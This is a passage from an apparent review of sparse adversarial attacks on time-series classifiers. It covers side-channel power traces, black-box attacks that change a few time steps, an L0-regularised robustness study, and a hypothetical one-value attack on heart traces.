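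One sample makes up only a fifth as much of a trace as one pixel does of a CIFAR-10 image, but other features of the task may explain the result. There are only two classes, and the networks were probably often wrong about single traces, since they needed roughly 100 to 340 traces to recover one byte of the key. A dozen or so would be enough if every answer were right. The information is also concentrated in a few places, whereas speech spreads it over thousands of samples. The harmful changes clustered around samples 1,900, 2,560 and 4,300, closely matching the positions of the samples most strongly related to the key.

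The changes were also large. For one type of network, the most common heights were −5.2 and 4.8, the two ends of the range shown for the search. An attack that could change the sample only within a small part of its range, as in the emotion test, might have failed here too.

Altering every trace was a poor defence. A network trained on altered traces needed about 20 of them to recover the key, compared with about 100 unaltered traces. The attack pushes traces labelled 0 towards 1 and traces labelled 1 towards 0, so a network can learn to infer the true label from the altered sample.

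Gu and colleagues therefore built a different defence, which inserts up to two extra instructions at each of the three places. Neither type of network could then recover the key from 10,000 traces. This defence changes more than one sample, because one processor cycle lasts three samples and an extra instruction delays everything after it. The delay alone gave some protection, since with random instructions in random places, one type of network also failed to recover the key and the other needed about 2,650 traces.

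### Twenty steps in a short series

A series of 100 readings should be a much easier target than a sound clip, because one reading is 1% of the input, about ten times the share of one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked series of 200 to 315 time steps, but changed 20 steps per round and up to 100 in total, about a third to half of the series.

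Their attack needs only the classifier's outputs. It divides the series into large regions, shifts each one slightly and measures how much the output changes. It then keeps dividing the most sensitive regions until it reaches single time steps. The attack was targeted and could change each value by at most 0.3. The table shows the average success rate over five networks, along with the rate for an equal number of randomly chosen steps.

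| Dataset | Steps × values per step | Classes | Chosen steps | Random steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UWave | 315 × 3 | 8 | 57.5% | 27.5% |
| Climate | 200 × 1 | 3 | 70.3% | 50.3% |
| Eye | 200 × 14 | 2 | 93.8% | 82.3% |

Choosing the steps well doubled the success rate on UWave but made little difference on Eye. The choice of network mattered at least as much as the choice of steps. On UWave, the attack succeeded on every series against one convolutional network, but on only 26% and 27% of series against two recurrent networks, which read the series one step at a time. Each test set had only 80 or 88 series.

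Ding and colleagues limited the number of time steps they changed mainly to evade a detector based on an autoencoder. On UWave, they found that the change needed a Euclidean length below 0.08 to evade it. Spread evenly over all 945 values, that allows a change of 0.0026 to each. (The paper gives less than 0.0001, apparently because they divided by 945 instead of its square root.) A single value could use the whole 0.08. But if the network responded equally to every value, the spread-out change would have about 31 times the effect of the single change, so changing one step would be enough only where the classifier depends heavily on that step.

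Liu, Li and Chen (2024), in *Evaluating Model Robustness Using Adaptive Sparse L0 Regularization*, ran sparse attacks on 128 collections of time series from fields such as healthcare and finance. They replaced the count of changed values with a smooth penalty:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ²)

where δᵢ is the change to value i. With σ = 0.1, a change of 0.01 counts as about 0.01 of a value, a change of 0.1 as half and a change of 1 as almost a whole one. The attack multiplies this penalty by only 0.00001, so altering all of a 100-value series adds at most 0.001 to the score it minimises. That gives it little reason to get down to one step. As its measure of sparsity, the study counts the values that stayed almost unchanged, not the series that a single change could break.

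None of these studies tested changing a single value in a heart trace. If a heartbeat is stored as 100 values, a program could try 50 replacements for each value in 5,000 queries, fewer than half as many as an average successful one-pixel attack needed on CIFAR-10. Someone would also have to check the altered traces by eye, because one value in such a short series can be the peak of the beat, and removing it might change a cardiologist's diagnosis as well as the classifier's.
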